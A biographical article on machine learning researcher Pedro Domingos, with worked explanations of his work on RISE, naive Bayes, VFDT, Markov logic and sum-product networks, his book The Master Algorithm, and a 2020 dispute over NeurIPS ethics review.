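# The career of Pedro Domingos, machine learning researcher and writer

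## Education and first research in Lisbon and Irvine, to 1999

Pedro Domingos (born in Lisbon in 1965) is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which programs improve from data rather than having every rule written by hand. He joined the University of Washington in 1999 and has been professor emeritus there since 2020. Researchers know him chiefly for Markov logic, a language that attaches weights to logical formulas, and general readers know him for his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*. He has won the SIGKDD Innovation Award and the IJCAI John McCarthy Award, which his IEEE speaker biography describes as among the highest honours in data science and AI.

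### Machine learning and classifiers

An ordinary program follows steps written by a programmer. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples of inputs with the right outputs, and a learning algorithm finds a way to get from one to the other. Domingos explained to Hamilton (2016), in *Banking on data*, that nobody knows how to write the steps for finding a tumour in a breast X-ray, but a computer can learn the task from X-rays with known diagnoses. The same algorithm can learn chess if it is given data about chess.

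Domingos's early research concerned classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of several classes, such as spam or not spam. A classifier receives each case as a list of features, which for a message might include the sender and the number of links. Researchers train it on one set of labelled cases and test it on others. If it gets 75 of 100 new cases right, they estimate its accuracy at 75%. The test cases have to be new because a program could score perfectly on the training cases just by storing them.

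Rule induction produces a classifier made of if-then rules, which people can read and check. Domingos (1997), in *A Unified Approach to Concept Learning*, gives the example rule that a thing is a robot if it is not organic, can move and has an IQ above 75. Instance-based learning stores the training examples instead of producing rules, and gives a new case the class of the most similar stored example. Similarity is hard to measure because features irrelevant to the class still add to the distance between cases and can outweigh the relevant ones.

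Naive Bayes classifies by multiplying probabilities. Suppose half of all mail is spam, the word "prize" appears in 40% of spam and 5% of other mail, and the word "meeting" appears in 10% of spam and 30% of other mail. For a message containing both words, the score for spam is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the score for other mail is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0075, so the program picks spam. The method is "naive" because this multiplication is correct only if the features are independent within each class, so that spam containing "prize" is exactly as likely to contain "meeting" as spam without it.

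### Lisbon, to 1992

Domingos earned a five-year degree in electrical engineering and computer science in 1988 from Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the Technical University of Lisbon. He completed a master's in the same subject in 1992, with a thesis on a memory model for programs that must reason in real time. He also taught there from 1987 to 1992.

From 1986 to 1989 he worked at INESC, a Lisbon institute for systems and computer engineering, first as an intern in the signal processing and speech recognition group and later as a researcher in computer graphics. There he wrote a software simulator for a family of Texas Instruments signal-processing chips and, with two colleagues, a 3D animation system called GEAR. In 1989–90 he developed an AI-based system for the Portuguese Army's Center for Psychotechnical Studies to help select personnel and assign them to jobs.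 For two years he also wrote a magazine column on the future of music technology.

Domingos became interested in machine learning as an undergraduate, when he came across a book titled *Artificial Intelligence* that had a single chapter on the subject. He told Hamilton he concluded from it that a machine that could not learn would never be very intelligent, since a person who matched it today would be ahead of it within a month. He also concluded that the state of the art was so primitive that a newcomer could still contribute, which was much harder in a mature field such as physics.

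### Irvine and the thesis

Domingos chose the University of California, Irvine, for his doctorate because it had several faculty members in machine learning, while most computer science departments in 1992 had at most one. A Fulbright scholarship, which the United States awarded to 20 of about 3,000 Portuguese candidates, helped to pay for the degree. Dennis Kibler, who had helped to develop instance-based learning, taught the introductory graduate course on machine learning and became his supervisor. Domingos's thesis grew out of a project for that course. *Design and Evaluation of the RISE 1.0 Learning System* (Domingos, 1994) described the first version of the thesis's central program in August 1994. Domingos received a master's degree from Irvine that year and finished the doctorate in 1997.

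The thesis merges rule induction and instance-based learning, each of which had a weakness that the other might repair. Rule inducers of the time used a "separate and conquer" strategy, in which they found a good rule, set aside the examples it covered, and looked for the next rule among the rest. Later rules therefore rested on fewer and fewer examples, and rules that cover only a handful tend to make many mistakes. Instance-based learners keep using all their examples, but they cannot easily use different features in different regions of the data.

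Domingos also answered a theoretical objection to such a merger. A mathematical result of the mid-1990s showed that all algorithms are equally accurate when averaged over every possible learning problem, so a gain on some problems means a loss on others. Domingos accepted the result but argued that most mathematically possible problems never occur in the real world, so it doesn't matter if a learner does badly on them.

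His program, RISE (Rule Induction from a Set of Exemplars), is based on the observation that a single example is a very specific rule. Four invented messages can show how it works.

| Message | Links | Sender | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | unknown | spam |
| 2 | 8 | unknown | spam |
| 3 | 0 | known | not spam |
| 4 | 1 | unknown | not spam |

RISE begins with four rules, one per message. The first is "if there are exactly 5 links and the sender is unknown, then spam". To measure how accurate the whole set is, the program classifies each message by the nearest rule that comes from another message. It gets three of the four right, but misclassifies message 4 because the nearest rule comes from message 1, which is spam.

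For each rule, RISE then finds the nearest example of the same class that the rule does not yet cover. It stretches the rule just far enough to cover that example, widening numerical conditions and dropping conditions on categories as needed. Rule 1 stretches to "5 to 8 links, sender unknown". Accuracy stays at three out of four, and RISE keeps the change because it chooses the simpler of two equally accurate rule sets. Rule 2 stretches into the same rule, so the two merge. Rule 3 has to cover message 4, which has a different kind of sender, so it becomes "0 or 1 links, any sender", and accuracy rises to four out of four. Rule 4 then merges with it. Two rules remain, and no further change is possible. RISE would have discarded any change that lowered the accuracy.

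RISE classifies a new case by the nearest rule, even if the case satisfies no rule exactly. For a numeric feature, the distance is how far the value lies outside the rule's range, divided by the feature's spread in the training data. For a categorical feature, RISE compares how often each class occurs with the case's value and with the rule's value. In this example, two-thirds of messages from unknown senders are spam and none from known senders are, so the difference is 2/3 for each class and the total distance is 4/3. RISE then squares the distance for each feature and adds the squares.

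A message with 4 links from an unknown sender has a distance of (1/8)² ≈ 0.02 from the spam rule and (3/8)² ≈ 0.14 from the other, so RISE classifies it as spam. If the sender is known, the distance from the spam rule grows to (1/8)² + (4/3)² ≈ 1.79, and RISE classifies the message as not spam.

RISE ends up as a pure instance-based learner if stretching its rules never helps, and as a pure rule inducer if the stretched rules cover every case. On most data it falls somewhere between the two.

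In *Unifying Instance-Based and Rule-Based Induction*, Domingos (1996) tested the program on 30 datasets from the public collection kept at Irvine, ranging from medical diagnosis to chess endgames. He split each dataset at random 50 times, using two-thirds of the examples for training and the rest for testing. He compared the program with PEBLS for instance-based learning, CN2 for rule induction and C4.5, which derives rules from decision trees. Ross Quinlan, who wrote C4.5, sat on the thesis committee.

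| Program | Average accuracy | Datasets where RISE was better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 79.7% | – |
| PEBLS | 78.3% | 20 / 8 |
| CN2 | 76.4% | 20 / 9 |
| C4.5 | 77.8% | 18 / 11 |

Domingos had used 15 of the datasets to tune all the programs, but RISE also led on the 15 he had held back. Its average margins were small. RISE was more accurate than both of its parent programs, PEBLS and CN2, on 14 of the 30 datasets, which is stronger evidence for merging the two approaches. Earlier hybrids had often been more accurate than one parent but less accurate than the other.

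He then removed parts of the program to see which mattered. Without the stretching of rules, average accuracy fell to 78.1%. When cases that no rule covered went to a default class instead of the nearest rule, it fell to 67.9%. Stretching lowered accuracy on some data. On sonar signals, accuracy was 83.8% with the plain stored examples and 77.9% with full RISE. RISE also produced much longer rule sets than CN2 or C4.5, and Domingos recommended C4.5 for very large datasets and for users who needed to read the result. He left neural networks out of the comparison because they took too long to train and adjust.

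In his thesis, Domingos also proposed a second algorithm, CWS, for large databases. Like the first, it grows its rules side by side and judges them as a set, but it starts with general rules and makes them more specific. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of examples. On a space shuttle database with deliberately corrupted labels, CWS took 11 hours, while Domingos estimated that the rule-producing version of C4.5 would need well over a month.

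### Naive Bayes with a false assumption

Domingos did his best-known work at Irvine with Michael Pazzani, another member of his thesis committee. The naive Bayes classifier assumes that features are independent within each class, but in practice they seldom are. For example, a spam message with the word "prize" is more likely than other spam to contain "winner". Researchers had therefore assumed that naive Bayes could not be the best possible classifier for such data, and often used it as a weak baseline for newer methods, but it kept performing better than they expected.

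In *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, Domingos and Pazzani (1997) first checked that naive Bayes really does perform well when features are dependent. On 28 datasets it averaged 79.1% accuracy, ahead of PEBLS (77.6%), C4.5 (77.2%) and CN2 (76.2%). The datasets contained many dependent features, so a lucky choice of datasets could not explain the result. The amount of dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in the accuracy gap between naive Bayes and the other methods.

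Their explanation distinguishes estimating a probability from choosing a class. If the true probability of class + is 0.51 and naive Bayes estimates it at 0.99, the estimate is badly wrong, but + is still the best choice. An error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate to the other side of 0.5.

They worked this out for a case in which the assumption fails completely. There are two equally likely classes, + and −, and three features, A, B and C. B is an exact copy of A, and C is independent of A within each class. A correct calculation ignores B, while naive Bayes treats it as fresh evidence and so counts A twice. Write p for P(+|A), the probability of + given A alone, and q for P(+|C). Then

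- true probability of + = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]
- naive probability of + = p²q / [p²q + (1 − p)²(1 − q)]

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the true probability of + is 0.24/0.38, about 0.63, and the naive Bayes estimate is 0.192/0.22, about 0.87. The estimate is far too high, but both probabilities favour +. If q is 0.1 instead, the true probability is about 0.31, which favours −, while the naive estimate is still 0.64. In general, the correct choice is + whenever q is above 1 − p, which is 0.2 here. Naive Bayes chooses + whenever q is above (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²], which is about 0.06 here. So when p is 0.8, the double counting leads to the wrong choice only if q is between 0.06 and 0.2.

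Domingos and Pazzani also proved that, for two classes, naive Bayes makes the best choice in half the space of possible probability values, although its probability estimates are exactly right only in a vanishingly small part of that space. A program that always answered + would also make the best choice in half of all cases, so the proportion is not impressive in itself. The evidence that real data tend to fall in the favourable half comes from the 28 datasets.

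The theorem assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, which is often untrue in medicine. A doctor who treats only when the probability of disease exceeds 80% would treat at 87% but not at 63%, although disease is more likely than not in both cases. Naive Bayes also cannot learn some simple concepts, even from perfect data. For example, if a case belongs to a class when at least 8 of its 25 features are present, naive Bayes wrongly includes cases with 6 or 7. On chess endgames, its accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 99.2% for C4.5.

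Domingos and Pazzani presented an earlier version of the argument in *Beyond Independence*, a paper given at a 1996 conference in Bari. The full article appeared in November 1997, and its publisher now counts about 2,000 citations to it.

### Return to Lisbon, 1997 to 1999

Fulbright scholars had to return to their own country for two years, so Domingos went back to Instituto Superior Técnico as an assistant professor in 1997. He taught undergraduate courses in machine learning and natural language processing and co-taught a graduate course on intelligent systems. In 1998 the Portuguese Science Foundation gave him a grant of 3.5 million escudos for work on data mining algorithms, and he won the best paper award for fundamental research at the main international conference on data mining. In 1999, having completed the two years, he became an assistant professor at the University of Washington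 in Seattle.

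## Research and awards at the University of Washington, 1999 to 2020

Domingos became an associate professor in 2004 and a full professor in 2012. He was a visiting associate professor at Stanford in 2005–06 and at Carnegie Mellon in 2008–09, where he taught a graduate course on Markov logic. A $310,000 early-career grant from the National Science Foundation in 2000 paid for part of his work on data streams. Later funding came largely from US defence agencies.

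Domingos lists twelve doctoral graduates in his CV, several of whom wrote the papers described below with him. Geoff Hulten went to Microsoft, Matt Richardson and Hoifung Poon to Microsoft Research, and Abram Friesen to DeepMind. Daniel Lowd became a professor at the University of Oregon, and Parag Singla at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi.

### Decision trees for data streams

A decision tree classifies a case by a series of tests on its features. For an email, the first test might be whether the sender is known, and the next might be the number of links. C4.5, one of the programs that Domingos had compared with RISE, chooses each test by comparing all the features on all the training examples that reach that point in the tree, so it has to keep the examples in memory. By 2000, large shops, banks and telephone companies were recording millions of transactions a day, far more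 than such a program could hold.

That year Domingos and Hulten described VFDT (Very Fast Decision Tree learner) in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*. VFDT reads each example once and doesn't store it. It uses the first examples in the stream to choose the test at the top of the tree, then passes later examples down the branches to choose the tests there.

The difficulty is to know how many examples each choice needs. VFDT can score a feature by its information gain, which measures how much the test reduces uncertainty about the class and runs from 0 to 1 when there are two classes. After a few examples, one feature may lead another by luck. Domingos and Hulten ruled this out with a result from statistics, the Hoeffding bound:

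ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples seen at that point in the tree, R is the range of the score, and δ is the risk of error that the user will accept. With probability 1 − δ, the true average of a quantity is no more than ε below the average observed so far. If the best feature so far outscores the second-best by more than ε, it is very probably the better of the two, and VFDT splits on it.

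With R = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, ε is about 0.09 after 1,000 examples and 0.03 after 10,000. If "sender" leads "number of links" by 0.06, the lead is too small after 1,000 examples, but VFDT can split after about 2,240, when ε falls below 0.06. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in ten million takes only 2.3 times as many examples.

Two almost equally good features could delay a split for a very long time, although the choice between them hardly matters. VFDT therefore treats them as tied and splits on whichever is currently better once ε drops below a set threshold. Domingos and Hulten set this threshold at 0.05, which ε reaches after about 3,200 examples. In one test, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 72.9% when they turned this rule off.

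They also proved that VFDT's tree will, on average, differ little from one built with unlimited examples at every point. The proof assumes that the source of the data does not change over time, which is often false for fraud or web traffic. In 2001, Hulten and Domingos published a version of VFDT for changing data.

For their main test, Domingos and Hulten generated examples from 14 artificial decision trees and gave VFDT and C4.5 the same 40 megabytes of memory. C4.5 was more accurate up to 25,000 examples because it reuses each example at several levels of the tree. C4.5 filled its memory at 100,000 examples, when its accuracy was 76.5%. VFDT kept learning from millions more examples and reached 88.7%.

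On real data, VFDT's advantage was speed. The task was to predict, from a week of web requests at the university, whether anyone on campus would visit a given site again in the next hour. C4.5, running on a machine with more memory, took 24 hours to learn from all 1.61 million training examples and was 75% accurate. VFDT started from a small tree built by C4.5, made one pass through the examples in about 24 minutes, and reached similar accuracy. Manapragada et al. (2018) built a successor that made fewer errors than VFDT on most of the datasets they tried.

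### Costs, influence and adversaries

Most classifiers of the 1990s gave all mistakes equal weight. MetaCost, which Domingos published in 1999, adjusts any classifier for the costs of different mistakes without changing its internal workings. It trains the classifier on many random samples of the training data and combines the results to estimate the probability of each class for each example. It then relabels each example with the class of lowest expected cost and retrains the classifier on the new labels. Suppose missing a disease has a cost of 10, a false alarm has a cost of 1, and a patient has a 20% chance of being ill. The expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the label "healthy" and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for "ill", so MetaCost labels the patient "ill". Weka, the University of Waikato's machine learning toolkit, has a version of MetaCost.

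Companies usually chose whom to advertise to based on the profit they expected from each person's own purchases. In *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), Domingos and Richardson also counted the expected profit from other people whom that customer would influence. A customer who buys little may be worth advertising to if many others follow their recommendations. In their model, each person's probability of buying depends on what their neighbours in a social network buy. They built such a network from 2.8 million film ratings on a recommendation site. There were too many possible groups of customers to check them all, so they proposed searches that add customers one by one as long as the expected profit rises. Richardson and Domingos later greatly reduced the computation needed in *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*. Choosing the most influential group became known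 as influence maximization. In 2003 other researchers showed that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method always solves it quickly, and found approximate methods with guaranteed quality.

Spammers change their messages to get past filters. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this as a game between spammer and filter. The spammer makes the lowest-cost changes that will get a message past a naive Bayes filter, and an improved filter calculates which incoming messages could be spam altered in this way. In one test, naive Bayes missed 94 of 481 unaltered spam messages, and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. These figures assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer expects an ordinary filter. *Adversarial classification*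 (2018), a paper on the same problem, calls this work pioneering and builds on it.

### Markov logic

First-order logic can express general rules about people and things, such as "everyone who smokes gets cancer". But a single smoker without cancer makes that rule false, and almost every useful rule about the world has exceptions. Contradictions are worse, because any statement follows from contradictory rules. Probability models handle exceptions well, but the standard ones describe a fixed list of variables and cannot express one rule that covers any number of people and the relations between them.

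Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov Logic Networks*, combined the two by attaching a weight to each logical formula. A state of the world that breaks a formula becomes less probable but not impossible. The probability of a state is

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ(x))

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a possible world, which settles whether each basic fact (such as "Anna smokes") is true or false.
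- wᵢ is the weight of formula number i.
- nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which formula i holds in that world. For a rule about everyone, each person is one case.
- Σ adds up the products wᵢnᵢ(x) for all the formulas, and exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to that total.
- Z is the sum of the exp values for all possible worlds. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, the rule "smokers get cancer" might have a weight of 1.5 in a case where Anna is the only person. The two basic facts are whether she smokes and whether she has cancer, so there are four possible worlds. In logic, an if-then rule counts as true for anyone who does not meet its condition, so only the world where Anna smokes and does not have cancer breaks this rule.

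| Anna smokes | Anna gets cancer | n | exp(1.5n) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| no | yes | 1 | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |

Z is the sum of the fourth column, about 14.4. If Anna smokes, only the last two rows remain possible, and the probability that she gets cancer is 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.07), or 0.82. A weight of 3 would raise this to 0.95. As the weight grows without limit, the probability approaches 1, and the rule behaves as it would in ordinary logic.

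If Anna does not smoke, her chance of cancer in the model is one half, because nothing in it describes non-smokers. Richardson and Domingos dealt with this by also giving a weight to each property on its own, which roughly captures how common smoking or cancer is.

With more people, each exception makes a world less probable. Other things being equal, a world with one healthy smoker is about 4.5 times less probable than a world with none, and a world with two is about 20 times less probable. Rules can also link people. With the added rule that friends have similar smoking habits, evidence that Anna smokes makes it more probable that her friend Bob does.

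People can write the formulas, and a program can learn the weights from data. It raises the weight of a formula that holds more often in the data than the current model predicts, and lowers the weight of one that holds less often.

Richardson and Domingos tested Markov logic on their own department. They collected 3,380 facts about its people, courses and publications, and asked four members to write down rules without seeing the data. This produced 96 formulas, such as "if a student is an author of a paper, so is the student's advisor". They used the formulas to predict who advised whom. They divided the department into five research areas and tested on each in turn, after learning the formulas' weights from the other four.

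They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted pairs that are correct, and recall is the share of real pairs that the method finds. A perfect method scores 1. In the harder version of the test, the programs' input did not label people as students or professors.

| Method | All other facts known | Roles unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Markov logic, volunteers' rules | 0.215 | 0.224 |
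| Markov logic, rules found by a program | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Logic alone, volunteers' rules | 0.059 | 0.048 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Bayesian network (another probability model) | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Adding weights made the volunteers' rules about four times as useful by this measure. All the scores were low, partly because the database was very incomplete. Markov logic also needed good rules, and it did worse than naive Bayes when it had only rules found by a program. The test covered a single department, whose members had written the volunteers' rules.

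Domingos and his students soon applied Markov logic to other tasks. With Singla, he used it to identify which entries in a database of computer science papers referred to the same publication. With Poon, he used it for semantic parsing, which turns sentences into logical statements of their meaning. Earlier programs had learned to do this from sentences labelled by hand, and theirs was the first to learn without labels. Their paper on this work won a best paper award at a 2009 conference on language processing.

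### The cost of inference and sum-product networks

The main weakness of Markov logic is the amount of computation needed for inference, or calculating probabilities from the model. Z is a sum over all possible worlds, and their number doubles with every additional fact. Anna's two facts give four worlds, but 20 facts give more than a million. The department's database had 4,106,841 possible facts. Exact calculation is feasible only in the smallest cases, and Richardson and Domingos pointed out that no general method could be expected to do much better, because Markov logic includes problems known to be extremely hard.

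Richardson and Domingos therefore estimated probabilities by sampling. Their program starts from one possible world and repeatedly redraws one fact at a time, given the facts connected to it. It then counts how often the fact in question is true. In the advisor test, this took between 1.6 and 24.4 minutes for each research area. Learning the weights by sampling would have taken 20 to 400 days by their calculation, because the program needs new estimates every time it adjusts them. They switched to a substitute measure, which scores how well the model predicts each fact from the facts connected to it, and learning took 16 minutes.

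In 2011 Poon and Domingos proposed a different solution, which was to learn only models for which exact inference is fast. As Poon and Domingos (2012) explain in *Sum-Product Networks*, the version of the paper they posted online, calculating Z takes only additions and multiplications. If a model arranges these efficiently from the start, nobody has to list all the possible worlds. A sum-product network is such an arrangement, with layers of weighted sums and products on top of simple true-or-false inputs. For Anna, it could be

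0.38 × [smokes] × (0.82 × [cancer] + 0.18 × [no cancer]) + 0.62 × [doesn't smoke] × (0.5 × [cancer] + 0.5 × [no cancer])

Each square bracket is an input, which is 0 if the evidence rules it out and 1 otherwise. Setting [no cancer] to 0 and the other inputs to 1 gives the probability of cancer when nobody knows whether Anna smokes. This is 0.38 × 0.82 + 0.62 × 0.5, or about 0.62, which is also the sum of the two cancer rows in the table of worlds. Setting every input to 1 gives Z, which is 1 here.

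Poon and Domingos proved that this procedure always gives the right answer if the network meets two conditions. All the parts that feed into the same sum must cover the same variables, and no product may multiply a part containing an input such as [cancer] by another part containing its opposite. The procedure takes time proportional to the size of the network.

A sum-product network saves work when it uses the same part many times, so it saves none with only two variables. A larger example is a distribution in which all strings of 20 zeros and ones with an even number of ones are equally probable, and all other strings are impossible. A model that lists the possible strings separately needs 524,288 entries, while the size of a sum-product network grows only in proportion to the length of the string. But many other distributions have no small sum-product network, so the method works only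 if the data suit it.

Poon and Domingos tested sum-product networks by hiding half of each picture and having the program fill in the rest. On a collection of 101 kinds of objects, with the left half hidden, the average squared error per pixel was 3,551 for sum-product networks and 9,043 for deep Boltzmann machines, a leading type of deep neural network at the time. The closest competitor was principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, with 4,234. Training a sum-product network on faces took about two hours on one processor, compared with 30 hours to more than a week for the deep networks. The completed pictures often looked blocky.

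Other groups also worked on sum-product networks. *Sum-product networks* (2020), a survey, cites versions for count data and for networks with a randomly generated structure. Domingos also returned to logic and applied the idea there. With his student Austin Webb, he designed Tractable Markov Logic, a restricted form of Markov logic in which inference is efficient. In his 2014 lecture *Principles of Very Large Scale Modeling*, he presented breaking a problem into a hierarchy of parts as the way to handle the computational demands of inference.

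### Awards

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence elected Domingos a Fellow in 2010, one of eight that year. In *Pedro Domingos elected AAAI Fellow*, his department, UW CSE, describes him as an expert in data mining and machine learning.

The 2014 lecture marked his Innovation Award from SIGKDD, the data mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery, which is the main professional society for computer scientists. The award is SIGKDD's highest for technical excellence. According to UW CSE (2014), the group honoured Domingos for research on data streams, cost-sensitive classification, adversarial learning and Markov logic. The first three correspond to VFDT, MetaCost and the work on spam filters.

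In 2015 the VFDT paper also won the Test of Time Award at KDD, SIGKDD's annual conference. The award goes to a paper from a KDD conference more than ten years earlier that has had an important impact on the field (UW CSE, 2015). The award committee said the paper "has initiated a lot of follow-up research" (quoted in the blog post *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, 2015).

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, 2019) gave Domingos its John McCarthy Award for contributions to machine learning and data science and for unifying logic and probability. The last phrase refers to Markov logic. The award is named after the researcher who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and goes to mid-career researchers with a record of influential results, usually 15 to 25 years after their doctorate. Domingos received it 22 years after his. *Professor Pedro Domingos receives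 IJCAI John McCarthy Award* (2019), the announcement from his department, by then renamed the Allen School, also lists VFDT, MetaCost, adversarial classification and the work on semantic parsing.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science elected Domingos a Fellow in 2020. The Allen School (2020) named Markov logic as a prominent reason.

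## The Master Algorithm, D. E. Shaw and emeritus status, 2012 to 2021

In 2012 Domingos began writing for people outside his research specialty. His article *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, published that year in the magazine Communications of the ACM, gives twelve practical lessons that textbooks seldom spelled out. One is that data alone are never enough. If each case has 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10³⁰ possible cases, and a million training examples leave almost all of them unseen. A program can classify the rest only by assuming something about them, such as that similar cases tend to belong to the same class. Another lesson is that collecting more data often improves a classifier more than designing a cleverer algorithm does.

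Domingos spent 2012–13 as a visiting scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He worked there with the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum on programs that would turn raw sensor data into an understanding of the situation, using Markov logic to join the parts. He was also writing a popular book. He told Gregory Piatetsky of KDnuggets (2014) that he wanted it to do for data science what *The Selfish Gene* had done for evolutionary game theory. Businesses everywhere were using machine learning, he said, and citizens, managers and policymakers needed a basic idea of how it turned data into predictions. He later told Hamilton that he had also written it because a reader from outside the field might have an idea that the specialists had missed.

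### The five schools

Basic Books published *The Master Algorithm* in September 2015. In it Domingos divides machine learning into five schools, which he calls tribes. Each has solved one important problem and tends to regard its own method as the key to all learning.

| School | Source of its ideas | Problem it solves | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolists | Logic | Learning rules that can combine into new chains of reasoning | Inverse deduction |
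| Connectionists | The brain | Finding which of many parts caused an error | Backpropagation |
| Evolutionaries | Natural selection | Learning the structure of a solution | Genetic programming |
| Bayesians | Probability theory | Dealing with uncertainty | Bayesian inference |
| Analogizers | Similarity | Learning from few examples and across subjects | Support vector machines |

Deduction goes from "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" to "Socrates is mortal". Inverse deduction starts with the two statements about Socrates and looks for the general rule that would connect them.

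Backpropagation trains neural networks, which pass signals through many adjustable connections. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two connections that multiply it by 0.5 and then by 2. The output is 1, but the right answer is 1.1. Raising the first multiplier by 0.01 would add 0.02 to the output, while raising the second by the same amount would add 0.005. Backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate the effect of every connection, then adjusts each one in proportion to its effect.

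Genetic programming generates many programs, keeps the ones that perform best and swaps parts between them. Domingos told Hamilton that evolutionary methods could build radios and robots from piles of parts.

Bayesian inference updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed and lands heads three times, the probability that it is two-headed rises from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 1/8), or about 0.89.

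The analogizers include the instance-based learners that Domingos had studied at Irvine. A support vector machine is a version of these learners that keeps only the examples near the boundary between classes. Domingos's favourite example of analogy is Niels Bohr's first quantum theory of the atom, which Bohr based on the solar system.

Domingos argues that since all five problems are real, no school's method can be enough by itself. His central hypothesis is that a single algorithm, which he calls the master algorithm, could derive all knowledge from data. In *Interview with Pedro Domingos* (2015), he defended the idea to Fast Forward Labs by comparing it with the universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program. People had once found it hard to imagine one machine doing two completely different jobs. The master algorithm would be as general in learning from data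 as the computer is in following instructions. It would take both data and existing knowledge as input and, like RISE, would only have to work on real-world problems.

Markov logic had already combined the symbolists' rules with the Bayesians' probabilities, and RISE had combined rules with similarity. The book's candidate for the master algorithm is Alchemy, a learning program based on Markov logic. It finds logical formulas by evolutionary search, sets their weights by gradual adjustment, as connectionists do, and judges the result by its probability given the data. Domingos acknowledges in the book that Alchemy could not yet handle the largest datasets.

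He also doubted that the five schools would be enough. In January 2016 he told Hamilton that a full merger was not far off, but he suspected that other major ideas were still undiscovered. A few months earlier he had been more definite. He predicted to Fast Forward Labs that the unifying theory would come from new ideas rather than from a combination of the old schools.

### Neural networks since 2015

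Neural networks were already the leading method for recognizing speech and images when the book appeared. Domingos pointed out that they had been popular before, in the 1950s and 60s and again in the 1980s, and that other schools had made progress on other problems. He regarded language as a natural task for symbolists, because people build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts.

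In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network that became the basis of large language models. Companies train these models by backpropagation, first to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. The models can translate, write programs and often learn a new task from a few examples. Domingos had said that only the analogizers knew how to learn from so few examples.

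The merger he expected has therefore not happened. One school took over most of the problems he had assigned to the others. Neural networks often use symbolic programs such as calculators and proof checkers, but mostly as tools, and the learning still relies on backpropagation. His broader claim has held up better. Transformers trained in much the same way now handle text, images and protein structures, so a single method covers many subjects.

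Domingos kept working on combining the schools. In 2018 the US Office of Naval Research gave him and his colleague Hannaneh Hajishirzi $1.2 million to develop a common way of representing neural and symbolic knowledge.

### The personal digital model

In the book, Domingos also predicted that a learning algorithm would eventually combine all of a person's data into one model of that person, which could recommend jobs, houses and dates as well as films. In 2015 Netflix recommended films and Amazon recommended products, but each company knew only one side of a customer. Domingos thought the combined model was years away, not decades, and that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon were racing to build it first. Google had the best position because most smartphones ran its Android system.

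He wanted such a model for himself, but not one owned by a company whose aim was to sell him things. He told Hamilton that a company that knew too much about its customers would have "too much power" over them. He also warned that customers would find it very hard to leave, because giving up a model that knew their lives better than they did would be like losing their memory.

His solution was a new kind of company, like a bank, that would hold people's data and models for a subscription fee and act only in their interest. General-purpose AI assistants have since become common, but people's data is still scattered across many companies.

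### Reception

Reviewers disagreed about how easy the book was to follow. A computer science educator writing in Times Higher Education found the examples clear and accessible. The Economist's reviewer thought Domingos "does a good job" of explaining the field but complained that he "constantly invents metaphors that grate or confuse". Kirkus Reviews warned that readers who knew no logic or computer theory would struggle, though it promised "fascinating insights" to those who persisted. New Scientist's reviewer called the book "compelling but rather unquestioning".

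In 2016 Bill Gates named *The Master Algorithm* as one of two books that everyone should read to understand AI. The other was *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is much more worried about the technology than Domingos is. In 2018 viewers spotted *The Master Algorithm* on the bookshelf behind the Chinese leader Xi Jinping during his new year's address.

The book brought Domingos a much wider audience. In 2016 alone he spoke at the OECD Forum in Paris, a White House workshop on AI law and policy, two TEDx events, and companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Uber.

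### D. E. Shaw and retirement from the university

In 2014, Domingos told Piatetsky that he expected to found a company one day, provided it was based on his research and could change the world. In 2018, he instead joined D. E. Shaw, an investment firm that trades largely by mathematical methods, and became a managing director and head of its Machine Learning Research group. The firm managed more than $50 billion in 2019.

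According to the D. E. Shaw group (2019), his team worked in parallel with the firm's existing machine learning staff. The Milken Institute, which hosted him as a conference speaker, described the team's job as independent research on the frontiers of machine learning in finance. He remained a professor at the University of Washington throughout. The firm still listed him as head of the group in August 2019, when it congratulated him on the John McCarthy Award, and he left later that year.

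He retired from the university in 2020 and became professor emeritus.

### The dispute over ethics review

Domingos already had that title when he became involved in a public dispute in December 2020. It began with the organizers of NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, who for the first time required most papers to include a statement about their possible effects on society. They also set up an ethics board and announced that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, for example if its methods or data reinforced unfair bias.

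In early December Domingos tweeted that it was "alarming" to see papers rejected in this way. He asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias in the reviews, and since when scientific conferences had policed ethics. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at Accenture, replied that people like him had no skills in qualitative research and so dismissed it all as a slippery slope. She believed ethical assessment could be as rigorous as other research.

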